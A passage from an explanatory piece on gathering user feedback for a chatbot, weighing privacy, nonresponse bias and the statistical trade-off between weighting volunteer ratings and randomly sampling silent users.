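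Quotas and demographic weights require people to reveal traits such as ethnicity or religion, which become more sensitive when linked to their conversations. Random requests for feedback need less of this information, because the developer already knows each session's chance of selection. The developer would still need some traits to study who refused. Asking everyone about the same prepared answers also avoids collecting private conversations, though it reveals less about what people need in their own lives. Community Alignment instructed its raters to discuss something important to them, such as family or religion, without including anything that could identify them. Leaving out those details will also remove some of the circumstances that shape a preference.

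The hardest objection to asking silent users for feedback is that they may have no opinion until asked. The agreement between voluntary and requested song ratings is only partly reassuring, because it covers songs that listeners had already cared enough to rate. A follow-up therefore also needs a "no preference" button. When choosing the target, the developer must decide whether indifferent people's responses should reduce the weight given to the views of those who care.

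### When to collect new feedback

Suppose the chatbot has a million users and 28,000 volunteers. Weighting the volunteers by frequency of use gives an estimate with a standard error of about half a point. A follow-up of 400 silent users has a standard error of 2.4 points but no selection bias if everyone answers. Weighting is therefore more accurate only if it leaves a bias of less than about 2.4 points. A developer can't tell whether it does from the volunteers' answers alone, and so needs some random follow-up even to learn that weighting would have been enough.

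Collecting new data is clearly better than correcting existing data when people's opinion of an answer affects whether they rate it, or when the target population includes people who have left or never joined. It is the only remedy when the answers on offer leave out what some people want. Correction is adequate when logged facts explain who responds, and it is the only option for researchers working with old data. If most people refuse the follow-up, the developer has only a second, smaller group of volunteers and must rely on sensitivity analysis. A limited budget is usually better spent on reaching nearly everyone in a small random sample than on collecting thousands more voluntary ratings.
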